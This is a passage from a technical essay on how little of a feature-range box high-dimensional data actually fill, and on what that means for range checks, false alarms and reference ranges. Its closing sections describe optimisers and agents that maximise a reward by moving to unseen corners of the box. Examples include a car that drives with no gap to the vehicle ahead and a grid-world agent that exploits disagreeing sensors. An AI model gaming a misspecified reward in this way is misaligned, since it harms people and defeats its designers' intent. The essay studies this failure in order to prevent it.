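The fall can also be faster than exponential. One of Zhao's examples is a randomly fluctuating signal measured at evenly spaced times. The correlation between two readings decays exponentially with the time between them. Suppose it decays to about 0.37 over the length of the recording. With ten readings, neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.90 and the dependence factor is 0.046%. With 100 readings over the same period, neighbours have a correlation of 0.99 and the dependence factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵. Each reading predicts the next more accurately when the sampling is finer, so each reading contributes a smaller factor. If the engineer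 instead lengthens the recording and keeps the sampling interval the same, the correlation between neighbours doesn't change and the fall is exponential.

### Entropy and total correlation

Correlation describes only linear dependence, so data of other shapes call for a more general measure. The *entropy* of a feature with probability density $p$ is

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\ln p(x)\,dx,$$

the average of $-\ln p$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. If the data spread evenly over an interval of width $w$, the density is $1/w$ everywhere and the entropy is $\ln w$. In the same way, data that spread evenly over a region of volume $v$ have an entropy of $\ln v$. Every uneven distribution over the same region has a lower entropy. *Fundamental Limits of Joint Target Detection and Parameter Estimation* (2026) uses this fact to justify treating $e^h$ as a volume, namely the smallest volume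 that could hold all the probability at that entropy.

The *total correlation* of $d$ features is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$T = h(X_1)+h(X_2)+\dots+h(X_d)-h(X_1,\dots,X_d).$$

Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011) credit total correlation, $T$, to Watanabe in *Multivariate information measures*. Despite its name, it measures every kind of dependence and is zero only if the features are independent. Changing a feature's units shifts its entropy and the joint entropy by the same amount, so $T$ doesn't depend on the units.

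Suppose the data spread evenly over an occupied region $S$ inside the box $B$, whose sides have lengths $w_1,\dots,w_d$. Then

$$\ln \text{vol}(S) = h(X_1,\dots,X_d) = \textstyle\sum_j h(X_j) - T$$
$$\le \textstyle\sum_j \ln w_j - T = \ln \text{vol}(B) - T.$$

The first line uses the even spread and the definition of $T$. The inequality holds because no distribution on an interval of width $w_j$ has an entropy above $\ln w_j$. Taking exponentials gives

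$$f \le e^{-T}.$$

Data that are spread evenly over the region they occupy therefore fill at most $e^{-T}$ of the box. The filled fraction equals $e^{-T}$ if each feature, taken alone, is also spread evenly over its range.

For the car whose sideways acceleration never exceeds 3 m/s², data spread evenly over the occupied region have a total correlation $T$ of 0.49 nats. The bound is then 62%, but the true filled fraction is 24%. It is lower because high speeds take up little of the region, so speed alone is far from evenly spread. The entropy of speed is 0.77 nats below the maximum for its range, and the entropy of turn sharpness is 0.16 nats below its maximum. Adding these shortfalls to $T$ gives 1.42 nats, and $e^{-1.42}$ is 24%. The same calculation gives the exact filled fraction for any data spread evenly over the occupied region.

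For Gaussian data, the total correlation $T$ is $-\tfrac12\ln\det R$ (*Sharp Berry-Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant of a Gaussian Sample Correlation*, 2026), so the dependence factor $\sqrt{\det R}$ equals $e^{-T}$. The proof above doesn't cover Gaussian data, because they don't spread evenly, but the ellipsoid calculation does. It gives a filled fraction of $e^{-T}$ times the shape factor, and the shape factor is below one whenever there are at least two features.

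### What each new feature must share

*Mutual information*, written $I$, measures how much the entropy of one feature drops when others are known. Timme and colleagues write the total correlation as a chain of such terms, one for each new feature:

$$T = \sum_{j=2}^{d} I(\text{features } 1 \text{ to } j-1;\ \text{feature } j).$$

*Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) derives a similar decomposition for continuous features. If each new feature shares at least $c$ nats with the earlier ones, the chain has $d-1$ terms of at least $c$, and evenly spread data fill at most

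$$f \le e^{-c(d-1)}.$$

This is an exponential fall, and $c$ can be small. For a Gaussian feature, a multiple correlation of 0.43 with the earlier features amounts to 0.1 nats. If each of 100 features shares that much, evenly spread data fill at most 0.005% of the box. By contrast, each new wheel-speed sensor on a straight road shares 3 to 4 nats with the earlier ones, so four or five sensors leave the box almost entirely empty.

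The filled fraction can fall exponentially even if some features share no information with earlier ones. In a fleet of unrelated cars, a new car's speed shares no information with the features of the earlier cars, but its turn sharpness shares 0.49 nats with its speed, so the total still grows in proportion to the number of cars. For evenly spread data, the fall is exponential exactly when $T$ plus the single-feature shortfalls grows at least in proportion to $d$. A constant average amount of shared information per feature is enough to meet this condition.

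Each term in the chain rule is the information a feature shares with all the earlier ones jointly, which can be more than it shares with any one of them. Suppose the first two features are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1. The third is their sum plus a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction, wrapped to stay between 0 and 1, so that 1.3 becomes 0.3. A plot of any two features shows an evenly filled square, and every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet any two features confine the third to a tenth of its range, so the data fill only 10% of the cube. The first term is zero and the second is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

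If a feature exactly copies an earlier one, the two share infinitely many nats, and the filled fraction drops to zero. *RanBox* (2021), which describes a method for finding small dense clusters in data, gives an example in which one variable appears ten times. A small box that covers a tenth of the range of each copy has a volume of 10⁻¹⁰. If the copies were independent, the expected number of events in that small box would be about a millionth for a data set of 10,000 events. The small box actually contains 1,000 events, because any event that falls inside it on one copy also does so on the other nine.

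### Data that do not spread evenly

The bound $e^{-T}$ can fail when the data are uneven and the occupied region has to hold only 99% of the probability. Suppose a monitoring system records 1,000 features. In 99% of the records, the features are independent and evenly spread over their ranges. In the other 1%, they all agree to within a sixtieth of the range, as the wheel sensors do. This agreement is rare but precise enough to raise the total correlation to about 41 nats, so the bound would put the filled fraction near 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. But the smallest region that holds 99% of the probability fills about 99% of the box, because most records are spread evenly over the whole box.

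*Fundamental Limits of Joint Target Detection and Parameter Estimation* makes the same distinction between a region that holds all the probability and one that holds most of it. For a single observation, its volume bound does not extend to regions that hold only most of the probability. *Universal geometric approach to uncertainty, entropy and information* assumes five properties for a measure of a distribution's volume and proves that only the exponential of entropy, $e^h$, has them all. That makes $e^h$ a natural measure of effective volume, but it can differ greatly from the volume of a 99% region.

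The problem disappears for many independent copies of the same system, such as a large fleet of similar cars. Nearly all the probability then lies in a *typical set*, whose volume grows exponentially with the number of copies, at a rate set by the entropy of one copy. *Intrinsic entropies of log-concave distributions* (2017) starts from this result. If the features have fixed ranges, each new car eventually multiplies the filled fraction by about $e^{-T}$ or less, even if the drivers use some speeds much more often than others.

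There is also a limit in the opposite direction. Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026), in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*, study what happens if each feature comes separately from its own marginal distribution. An engineer can imitate this by *column shuffling*, which means permuting each feature's recorded values separately. If the total correlation is at most $C$, a region that holds a share $\alpha$ of the real probability must receive at least

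$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{H(\alpha)+C}{\alpha}\right)$$

of the shuffled probability, where $H(\alpha) = -\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.99$ and $C = 1$ nat this is 34%, and the number of features doesn't enter the calculation.

If the total correlation stays bounded as features are added, the share of shuffled states that land in the occupied region can't fall exponentially. In the Gaussian example with $m_j^2 = 1/j^2$, the total correlation never exceeds 0.35 nats, and at least 67% of shuffled states would land in a region that holds 99% of the real ones. That share is a probability. The region's share of the box's volume still shrinks in this example, but only because of the shape factor.

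### Dependence without correlation

If data are spread evenly over a square with sides parallel to the axes, rotating the square by 45 degrees leaves the correlation at zero but reduces the filled fraction from all of its box to half. The rotation also makes the features dependent, because a high value of one now leaves only a narrow interval for the other. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) gives a formula for the total correlation of data after such a transformation. Rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged but alters the entropies of the individual features, so here the total correlation rises from 0 to 0.31 nats.

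A ring is a more extreme case. Some sensors report the angle of a rotating shaft as two signals, its sine and its cosine. Small errors in signal strength spread the readings into a ring around the origin. Suppose the readings are spread evenly between the radii 0.95 and 1.05. For every point $(x, y)$ on the ring, the point $(-x, y)$ is equally likely, so the correlation is exactly zero. The correlation matrix then has a determinant of 1, and the Gaussian formula gives a filled fraction of $\pi/4$, or 79%.

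The ring's area is $\pi(1.05^2-0.95^2)$, or 0.628. The box around it is 2.1 on each side and has an area of 4.41, so the ring fills only 14% of it. The total correlation is about 1.75 nats, which limits the filled fraction to at most 17%. This entropy bound is close to the actual 14%, while the formula based on correlation gives a fraction more than five times too high.

Most of the empty space is the hole in the middle, which takes up 64% of the box. If a broken wire sets both signals to zero, the reading is at the centre of the hole. No shaft angle produces this reading, but both values are in the middle of their ranges, so the range check accepts it. A check based on the Gaussian ellipse would accept it too, because the centre of the ring is the mean of the data.

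Five independent shafts give ten uncorrelated features. The five rings together fill 0.14⁵ of the box, or about 0.006%. The Gaussian formula gives 0.25%, about 42 times as much, and all the empty space in that estimate comes from the shape factor.

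## Is the box empty even when the features are independent?

Whether the box is empty depends on how each feature is distributed. If independent features are spread evenly over their ranges, every part of the box is as likely as any other part of the same size, so a region that holds 99% of the probability takes up 99% of the box in any number of dimensions. If the independent features are Gaussian, most of the box is empty once there are more than a few features.

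A box can be empty because the features depend on one another or because the data thin out towards its corners. It can also look empty because there are too few records to cover it. More records from the same source will fill the gaps left by a small sample but not those left by dependence, and with Gaussian features they make the box emptier.

### The ball in the cube

Introductions to high-dimensional data often compare a cube with the largest ball that fits inside it.

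| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |

In ten dimensions, 99.75% of the cube's volume lies outside the inscribed ball, mostly towards the corners. If ten independent features are spread evenly over their ranges, about 99.75% of the training records lie outside the ball too, so the large volume there doesn't show that the corners are empty.

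For independent Gaussian features, the occupied region is a ball, so the table does measure how empty the box is. Its percentages are the shape factor, and the dependence factor is 1.

When the features are independent, the corners are empty because a state there needs extreme values of every feature at once. A Gaussian feature is more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. Ten independent Gaussian features are all that far from their means in about two of every 10²⁶ records. Such a combination is still possible, whereas no road car can drive around a 5-metre circle at 28 m/s.

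Other independent features can fill far less of the box than Gaussian ones do. Suppose a system records ten independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with an average of one minute, so short waits are common and long ones increasingly rare. The density depends only on the sum of the waits, so the smallest region with a given probability contains every state whose sum is below a limit $c$. With $d$ features, that region has volume $c^d/d!$ and the smallest box containing it has volume $c^d$, so the filled fraction is $1/d!$. For ten features this is about 0.00003%, roughly 9,000 times less than for Gaussian data.

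### How the rule for "occupied" changes the answer

These fractions assume that the box just touches the occupied region, but real training ranges seldom fit that closely. For ten independent Gaussian features, the ball that holds half the probability has a radius of 3.06 standard deviations, and the ball that holds 99% has a radius of 4.82.

| Training records | Average distance of the extremes from the mean | Filled fraction, 50% rule | Filled fraction, 99% rule |
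|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.14% | at most 13% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.025% | at most 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.0024% | 0.23% |

With 10,000 records, about 1% of the larger ball's volume sticks out through the faces of the box, so 2.3% is an upper limit but close to the true figure.

The choice of rule changes the filled fraction almost a hundredfold, so a filled fraction is hard to interpret unless the rule is given with it. The number of records matters nearly as much. Every tenfold increase in records adds a few more extreme values, which widen the box, but the ball stays the same size.

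### Too few records

Suppose an engineer has a million records of independent, evenly spread features, and cuts each feature's range into ten equal intervals.

| Features | Cells | Share of cells with at least one record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 million | 63% |
| 8 | 100 million | 1% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.01% |

With ten features, a million records can fall in at most a million cells, or one in 10,000. Covering 99% of the cells would take about 46 billion records. The occupied region is still the whole box, so a check that accepted only the cells seen in training would reject 99.99% of new normal states.

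An empty cell is evidence of dependence only when independent features would probably produce a record there. Suppose 10,000 records from two wheel-speed sensors are divided into 100 cells, each 3 m/s wide. If the readings were independent and evenly spread, each cell would hold about 100 records. The cells far from the diagonal are empty, which a small sample can't explain. In the ten-feature example, the expected number of records per cell is 0.0001, so an empty cell is not evidence of dependence.

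An engineer can get around this by looking at two or three features at a time, but she may miss a dependence that involves more of them. She can also use coarser cells. If she cuts each of the ten ranges in half, there are only 1,024 cells, and each should hold nearly a thousand records. But a band as thin as the one for wheel speeds can pass through cells that size without leaving many empty.

### Normal states outside the box

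A range check needs far fewer records because it uses only the two ends of each range. It can still reject a normal state if a new record falls slightly outside a training range. A simple argument about order gives the probability of such a *false alarm*.

Take one continuous feature, with $n$ training values and one new value from the same source. Each of the $n+1$ values is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is the highest with probability $1/(n+1)$. It is the lowest with the same probability. It therefore falls within the training range with probability

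$$1-\frac{2}{n+1}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

If the $d$ features are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the new state falls inside the box with probability

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d \approx e^{-2d/n}.$$

The distribution of each feature makes no difference, as long as ties are impossible. The false-alarm rates are as follows.

| Features | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
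|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 86% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 86% | 18% |

Keeping false alarms near 1% takes about 200 records per feature, so the number of records needed grows linearly with the number of features. The number needed to cover the cells grows exponentially.

Dependent features obey a similar limit. A new state is outside the range of any one feature with probability $2/(n+1)$, and the probability that it is outside at least one range can't exceed the sum, so the false-alarm rate is at most

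$$\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, obtains the same bound by counting. A record lies outside the smallest box around the others only if it alone has the lowest or highest value of some feature, so at most $2d$ records can. If the new record is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ records, it lies outside the box around the other $n$ with probability at most $2d/(n+1)$. The argument requires the new record to come from the same source as the old ones. The thesis is about data streams into which an adversary inserts records, so the bound covers only the records that the adversary didn't choose.

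For 1,000 records and 100 features, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 20%, barely above the 18% rate for independent features. If the 100 features are copies of one another, the rate is only 0.2%, because they all leave their ranges together. But dependence doesn't always reduce false alarms. On the ring of sine and cosine signals from a rotating shaft, one signal is near zero whenever the other is at an extreme, so a reading almost never leaves both ranges at once and the rate is almost exactly the bound.

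### Blood tests

Medical laboratories face the same problem when they compare several results with separate reference ranges. Each range usually covers 95% of healthy people, so if the tests are independent, a healthy person has a 90.25% chance of being within range on both of two tests, but only a 36% chance of being within range on all twenty of twenty tests.

Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated serum ferritin and transferrin saturation, two tests used to diagnose anaemia. They compared a separate range for each test with an ellipse designed to hold 95% of the simulated people. These are their results for girls and young women, with 1,000 people in each simulated sample.

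| Correlation between the tests | People outside at least one range | Share of people outside the ellipse whom the ranges flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.5% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 7.8% | 68% |

With stronger correlation, the ranges produced fewer false alarms but missed more unusual combinations. At a correlation of 0.8, they passed about a third of the people outside the ellipse and still flagged more people in total than the ellipse did. Every simulated person came from the reference distribution, so the last column measures how much the two methods agree, not how many illnesses the ranges would miss.

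### An average is not a guarantee

The formula for false alarms gives an average over many possible training sets, so the box from any one training set may be much too small. With 39 records of one feature, the range holds 95% of new values on average, but in 41% of training sets it holds less. For this reason, Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja (2020) argue in *Reference range* that intervals with only an average guarantee are unsuitable as medical reference ranges.

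A construction from the 1940s gives a guarantee for the individual box. Holcombe (2025), in *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*, traces it to Wilks, Wald and Tukey. The construction starts with the record that has the lowest value of the first feature, slices off the space below that value and sets the record aside. It does the same at the highest value, then repeats both steps for each remaining feature, using only the records that are left. The space left after $2d$ slices is a box.

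The probability outside the sliced box varies from one training set to another according to a known distribution, Beta$(2d,\,n+1-2d)$, however the features depend on one another. Its average is $2d/(n+1)$, the same as the bound above. The range check's box contains the sliced box, so the probability outside it is no larger. With 1,000 records and ten features, an engineer can be 95% confident that the range check will reject no more than about 2.8% of normal states. *Distribution-free hyperrectangular tolerance regions for setting multivariate reference regions in laboratory medicine* (Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja, 2024) uses Tukey's results to build box-shaped reference regions for blood tests, where an earlier method had only a simulation to support it.

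### What the theory of learning rectangles guarantees

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, describes a standard exercise in learning theory about the same box. The learner sees random points in the plane, each labelled as inside or outside a hidden rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The learner answers with the smallest such rectangle that contains all the inside points, which is the box a range check uses.

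This answer always lies within the hidden rectangle, so the only possible error is to leave out some of the inside. To bound that error by $\varepsilon$, draw a strip along the inner edge of each side of the hidden rectangle, wide enough to hold a probability of $\varepsilon/4$. If every strip contains at least one example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four and leaves out at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that $m$ examples all miss a given strip is $(1-\varepsilon/4)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. The chance of missing any of the four is therefore at most $\delta$ if

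$$m \ge \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}.$$

In two dimensions, $(4/\epsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ examples are enough to keep the error at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, that is 351 examples. In $d$ dimensions there are $2d$ strips, one along each face of the box, so $2d$ replaces both fours in the formula. For ten features, about 2,400 examples are then enough.

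Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, removed the factor of $\ln(2d)$ that this argument introduces. The proof covers every class of regions in which the overlap of any two regions is also in the class, as is true of boxes. The error of the tightest fit is then at most a constant times $(v+\ln(1/\delta))/m$, where $v$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that regions of the class can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. For boxes, $v = 2d$. Apart from the constant, no learning method can guarantee a better rate for every distribution.

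All these results assume that the hidden region is a box. The tightest fit doesn't use the outside points, as *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) points out, so they can't correct it if the assumption is wrong. Healthy wheel-speed readings form a thin band, and the smallest box around that band also contains much space outside the band. The bound on false alarms still holds, because the counting argument doesn't depend on the region's shape, but the box is no longer guaranteed to reject every point outside the region.

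An engineer who builds a range check usually has no outside points anyway. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learning from positive examples alone, which they relate to detecting unfamiliar inputs. They note that such examples "give no information about the negative region". Anything the learner concludes about that region must come from an assumption about its shape.

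Boxes are an unusually convenient assumption. Ben-David and colleagues restate an older theorem that positive examples suffice to learn a class of regions only if the overlaps of finitely many of its regions form a class with finite VC dimension. Half-planes fail this test because their overlaps include polygons with any number of corners. Suppose the safe states are those on one side of an unknown straight line, and the training records lie on a circle within that side. The records guarantee safety only within their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Every new point on the circle falls outside that hull, however many records there are.

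### More features, more false alarms and more empty space

Each car in the fleet of unrelated cars adds two features, its speed and how sharply it turns, and the speed restricts how sharply it can turn. With 1,000 training records, the false-alarm rate rises as the filled fraction of the box falls.

| Cars | Features | False alarms | Filled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4% | 24% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.08% |
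| 10 | 20 | 3.9% | 0.00007% |
| 50 | 100 | 18% | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁹% |

If the range check rejects a state, it will still reject that state after a feature is added. It will also catch any fault that pushes the new feature out of range. But each new car also adds a way for speed and turn sharpness to disagree while both stay in range, and the check misses all of those faults. It also rejects more normal states as cars are added.

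Widening the ranges is the obvious way to reduce false alarms, but it also enlarges the box. For 100 independent Gaussian features and 1,000 records, extending every range by a tenth of its length at each end cuts the false-alarm rate from 18% to about 2% and multiplies the volume of the box by $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million.

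## What happens when an agent maximises a reward inside the box?

An agent that maximises a reward will move towards an empty part of the box if the reward is highest there. The false-alarm rates of a range check are calculated on the assumption that new states come from the same source as the training data. That assumption fails here because the agent chooses its own states.

### A car that closes the gap

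Suppose a car records its speed and its gap to the car in front. In training, the drivers always stay between 1.5 and 2.7 seconds behind, at speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. The gap therefore ranges from 0 metres in a stationary queue to 81 metres at 30 m/s, and the box has an area of 30 × 81, or 2,430. At speed $v$ the gap varies over an interval of $1.2v$ metres. Integrating this width from 0 to 30 m/s gives an area of 540, so the data fill about 22% of the box.

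The designer wants the car to make progress without dropping far behind the traffic, and writes

$$r = \frac{\text{speed}}{30} - 0.5\times\frac{\text{gap}}{81}.$$

In the training data, the shortest gap at speed $v$ is $1.5v$ metres, which limits the reward to about $0.024v$. The best training state is therefore 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, which is sensible motorway driving, but an agent gets the most reward in the box by driving at 30 m/s with no gap.

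| Speed | Gap | Reward | Range check | Within the training drives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 | accepts | yes |
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 0.72 | accepts | yes |
| 30 m/s | 20 m | 0.88 | accepts | no |
| 30 m/s | 0 m | 1.00 | accepts | no |

Both numbers in the last row are within their training ranges, because the drivers often reached 30 m/s and often stopped right behind another car. Each metre the agent closes adds 0.006 to the reward, so an agent that improves its driving in small steps also moves towards this state. About 7.7% of the box has a reward above 0.72, and none of the training data lie in that part.

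The reward has no penalty for collisions, and none was necessary on the training drives because the drivers kept their distance. If the designer cuts the weight on the gap from 0.5 to 0.01, the extra reward for driving with no gap drops from 0.28 to less than 0.006, but the agent still prefers no gap. If the designer had rewarded long gaps instead, the best state in the box would be 30 m/s with a gap of 81 metres, which is also in the training data.

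### Two more features

Suppose the designer adds cabin noise and power use, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. At any given speed, each varies over only a fifth of its range, between 0 and 0.2 at a standstill and between 0.8 and 1 at 30 m/s. Each new feature cuts the filled fraction of the box to a fifth of its previous value, from 22% to 4.4% and then to 0.9%.

The designer also subtracts 0.25 times each new feature from the reward. The best training state is still 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, now with noise and power at 0.8, and its reward is 0.32. The best state in the box still has a reward of 1.0, for a car travelling at 30 m/s with no gap, no noise and no power. The highest reward in the box is now 3.1 times the highest in the training data, up from 1.4 times with two features.

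A real car can close the gap but can't drive silently at that speed, so an agent on a road would reach only part of this corner. A program that searches a table of settings or a learned model of the car isn't limited in this way.

### Why a linear reward peaks at a corner

When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the agent can maximise each term separately, because the box lets each feature vary independently of the others. Every feature with a positive weight goes to the top of its range and every feature with a negative weight goes to the bottom, which puts the maximum at a corner of the box. A box with ten features has 1,024 corners, and the signs of the weights determine which corner is the maximum, whether or not any data lie nearby.

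For Gaussian data, the touching ellipsoid gives a fair comparison. Measure each feature from its mean in standard deviations, so that the box runs from $-r$ to $r$ on every axis. The maximum over the box is

$$r\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_d|).$$

Every point of the ellipsoid is $Ay$ for some $y$ of length at most $r$, where $AA^\top = R$, the correlation matrix. The reward at that point is $w^\top A y$, which is largest when $y$ points along $A^\top w$. The maximum over the ellipsoid is therefore

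$$r\sqrt{w^\top R\,w}.$$

If ten features have a correlation of 0.9 between every pair and each weight is 1 or −1, then $w^\top R\,w = 1+0.9s^2$, where $s$ is the sum of the weights.

| Weights with the less common sign | Box maximum divided by ellipsoid maximum | Share of the 1,024 sign patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 41% |
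| 5 | 10 | 25% |

The maximum reward in the box is only 5% higher than in the ellipsoid if all the weights share a sign, but ten times as high if half are positive and half negative. The ellipsoid fills 0.000024% of the box in every row, so you can't tell from that fraction alone how badly maximising a reward in the box will mislead an agent.

The same ratios apply if we compare with the best record in training. The reward is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top R\,w}$, so its highest value among the records is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as each feature's highest value, and that number cancels from the ratio.

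With independent features the ratio would be $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, whatever the signs. Correlation lowers the ratio for rewards that push the features the way they already move together, and raises it for rewards that push them apart. For evenly split signs the ratio is $\sqrt{d/(1-\rho)}$, which is 32 at a correlation of 0.99 and grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

Negatively correlated features cause problems when their weights have the *same* sign. The careful drivers in the earlier example took sharp turns only at low speed. A reward that adds speed and turn sharpness, each divided by its maximum, never exceeds 1.13 in their data, but in the box it reaches 2.0, at 30 m/s on a circle with a radius of 5 metres.

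Designers have a reason to write rewards of the dangerous kind. When a good feature and a bad one rise together, as speed does with noise or output with cost, someone has to decide how much of the bad to accept for more of the good. A reward that weighs the two against each other is an ordinary way to do that.

Any convex reward has a maximum at a corner of the box, but a reward that penalises distance from a target speed can peak in the middle. Wherever the peak is, a program that only tries random settings within the ranges will mostly try settings outside the region the data covers, because nearly all of the box is empty.

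### When the weights come from data

Many rewards and predictions use weights fitted to data, and correlated features make those weights unreliable. If ten features nearly always rise and fall together, the data show clearly what happens when they all rise, but little about what happens when half rise and half fall.

In a least-squares fit, the variance of the fitted weights along a unit direction $u$ is proportional to $u^\top R^{-1}u$. With correlations of 0.9, this variance is 91 times as large for a contrast between the features as for their common movement. The fit can therefore give two nearly identical features large weights of opposite sign by chance, and a search of the box will then choose the corner where the two features differ most.

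One example is the prediction profiler in JMP, a statistics program. A user moves a slider for each factor to see how a model's prediction changes. The profiler can also find the settings with the best prediction, and by default it searches the box of data ranges. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear model to records of diabetes patients. The model predicted disease progression from ten factors, including age, body mass index and six blood measurements. Its accuracy was middling, explaining 44% of the variation in patients held out of the fit.

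When asked for the settings with the highest predicted progression, the tool returned high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol. Each level was within its range in the data, but no patient can have this combination because total cholesterol includes LDL.

To measure how far this imaginary patient was from the real ones, Ash and colleagues used *leverage*,

$$h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x,$$

where $x$ holds the patient's factors and $X$ is the table of training records. Leverage rises with the squared distance from the centre of the data, measured along the same kind of ellipsoid as above. The highest value among the training patients was 0.18. The imaginary patient's was 8.62, which puts it about seven times as far out as the most extreme real patient.

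The variance of the predicted average is the leverage times the variance of the model's errors, so higher leverage makes the prediction more uncertain. At a leverage of 8.62, the standard error of the prediction is about 2.9 times the typical scatter of patients around the model, compared with at most 0.42 times for the training patients. These figures assume that the linear model still holds so far from the data, which is doubtful.

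### Searches that miss a minimum in the middle of the data

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure with wine. A neural network predicted critics' scores from chemical measurements, and a search for the highest predicted score returned a wine with both high acidity and high pH, even though higher acidity goes with lower pH in the data and in chemistry.

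Nobody can check how good that wine really is, so they also ran tests on seven mathematical functions with known minima. For each function, they drew 1,000 records from a Gaussian distribution with randomly chosen correlations and fitted a model to them. They then searched the box for the point with the lowest prediction and calculated the function's true value there. They repeated this with ten data sets per function and three kinds of model, for a total of 210 searches. The results for neural networks are below, and lower values are better.

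| Function | Features | Best training record | Point chosen in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 2 | 2 | 2,384 |
| Peaks | 2 | −4.95 | −6.30 |
| Griewank | 4 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Powell | 4 | 110 | 9,026 |
| Quintic | 5 | 236 | 5,069 |
| Qing | 8 | 54 | 2,226 |
| Rastrigin | 10 | 63 | 238 |

For six of the seven functions, the best training record was better on average than the point the search found. The true minimum of each of these six was at the centre of the training data, so the search did not have to move far from the data to find it. The exception was Peaks, where the search found a point close to the true minimum of −6.55.

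The type of model made a large difference. On the Powell function, the points chosen with a linear model had an average true value of 30,014, compared with 9,026 for neural networks and 689 for random forests. A random forest predicts by averaging training outcomes, so it can't predict anything better than the best outcome in its training data. A linear model has no such limit, and its predictions keep improving all the way to the corner of the box.

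When Shi and colleagues limited the search to an ellipsoid around the data, it gave a better answer than searching the box in 159 of the 210 cases and a worse one in 36. Those 36 cases show that an empty region sometimes contains a good state. A search that relies on the model there will occasionally find one, but the engineer can't tell from the prediction whether the state it found is good.

This kind of error can occur even when features are uncorrelated. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2024) ran similar tests with independent features. They compared the box with the convex hull of the training data by measuring the gap between the predicted and true values at the chosen point. With two Gaussian features, the median error in the hull was 0.87 times the error in the box for one function and equal to it for another. In a test with 20 features, it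 was 0.09 times the error in the box.

These tests used different functions, so the number of features isn't the only thing that changed. In another experiment, Zhu and Burer kept the problem the same and varied the number of features. A program had to minimise a weighted sum while staying within a distance of 1 from the origin, but it could estimate the distance only with a neural network trained on 1,000 noisy examples. Restricting the program to the hull gave a median error 0.90 times that of the box with five features and 0.19 times with ten. With ten features, the box's median error was therefore about five times the hull's.

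### When staying near the data costs little

In another example from Ash and colleagues, keeping the search near the training data ruled out almost nothing of value. A company made steel drive shafts from metal powder and had to scrap a whole production run if any part had a pitted surface. The researchers trained a neural network on records of 6,253 runs and searched for the settings with the lowest chance of failure.

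When constrained only by the ranges, the search found settings that broke the usual relations between many of the process variables. The researchers then added a limit on the distance from the data and searched again. The two solutions had "practically equivalent" overall scores, but the second had much more plausible settings.

One likely reason is that only 4.5% of runs failed, and a predicted chance of failure can't fall below zero, so going to a corner couldn't lower it much. A linear prediction of disease progression has no lower or upper limit. However, the comparison is between two predictions, and Ash and colleagues don't report that the company tried either setting.

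Zhu and Burer found a somewhat larger difference when they set avocado prices in eight regions of the United States to maximise predicted profit. With each price inside its own historical range, the best predicted profit for one week was $39.51 million. Requiring the eight prices together to lie within the convex hull of past prices as well lowered it by about 4%, to $38.02 million. With neither limit, and prices allowed up to $2.00, it was $45.84 million. The per-region ranges alone therefore accounted for most of the reduction in predicted profit, but the actual profit at any of these prices is unknown.

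A small difference in predicted reward is a good reason to stay near the data rather than accept the corner, because the engineer gives up little by doing so. The car with a weight of 0.01 on its gap gains almost nothing by driving with no gap, but a crash is just as bad whatever the weight.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Fitted models and software searches show clearly that a maximiser can pick an unseen combination within the ranges. The evidence for reinforcement-learning agents is more indirect. The closest precedent is the grid world of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where two terrain sensors disagree only about lava. When an agent took the designed reward literally, it went to the cells where the sensors disagreed. The reward had put its weight on one sensor, and nothing in training distinguished this from putting it on the other. This agent calculated its route from a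 known map rather than learning by trial and error.

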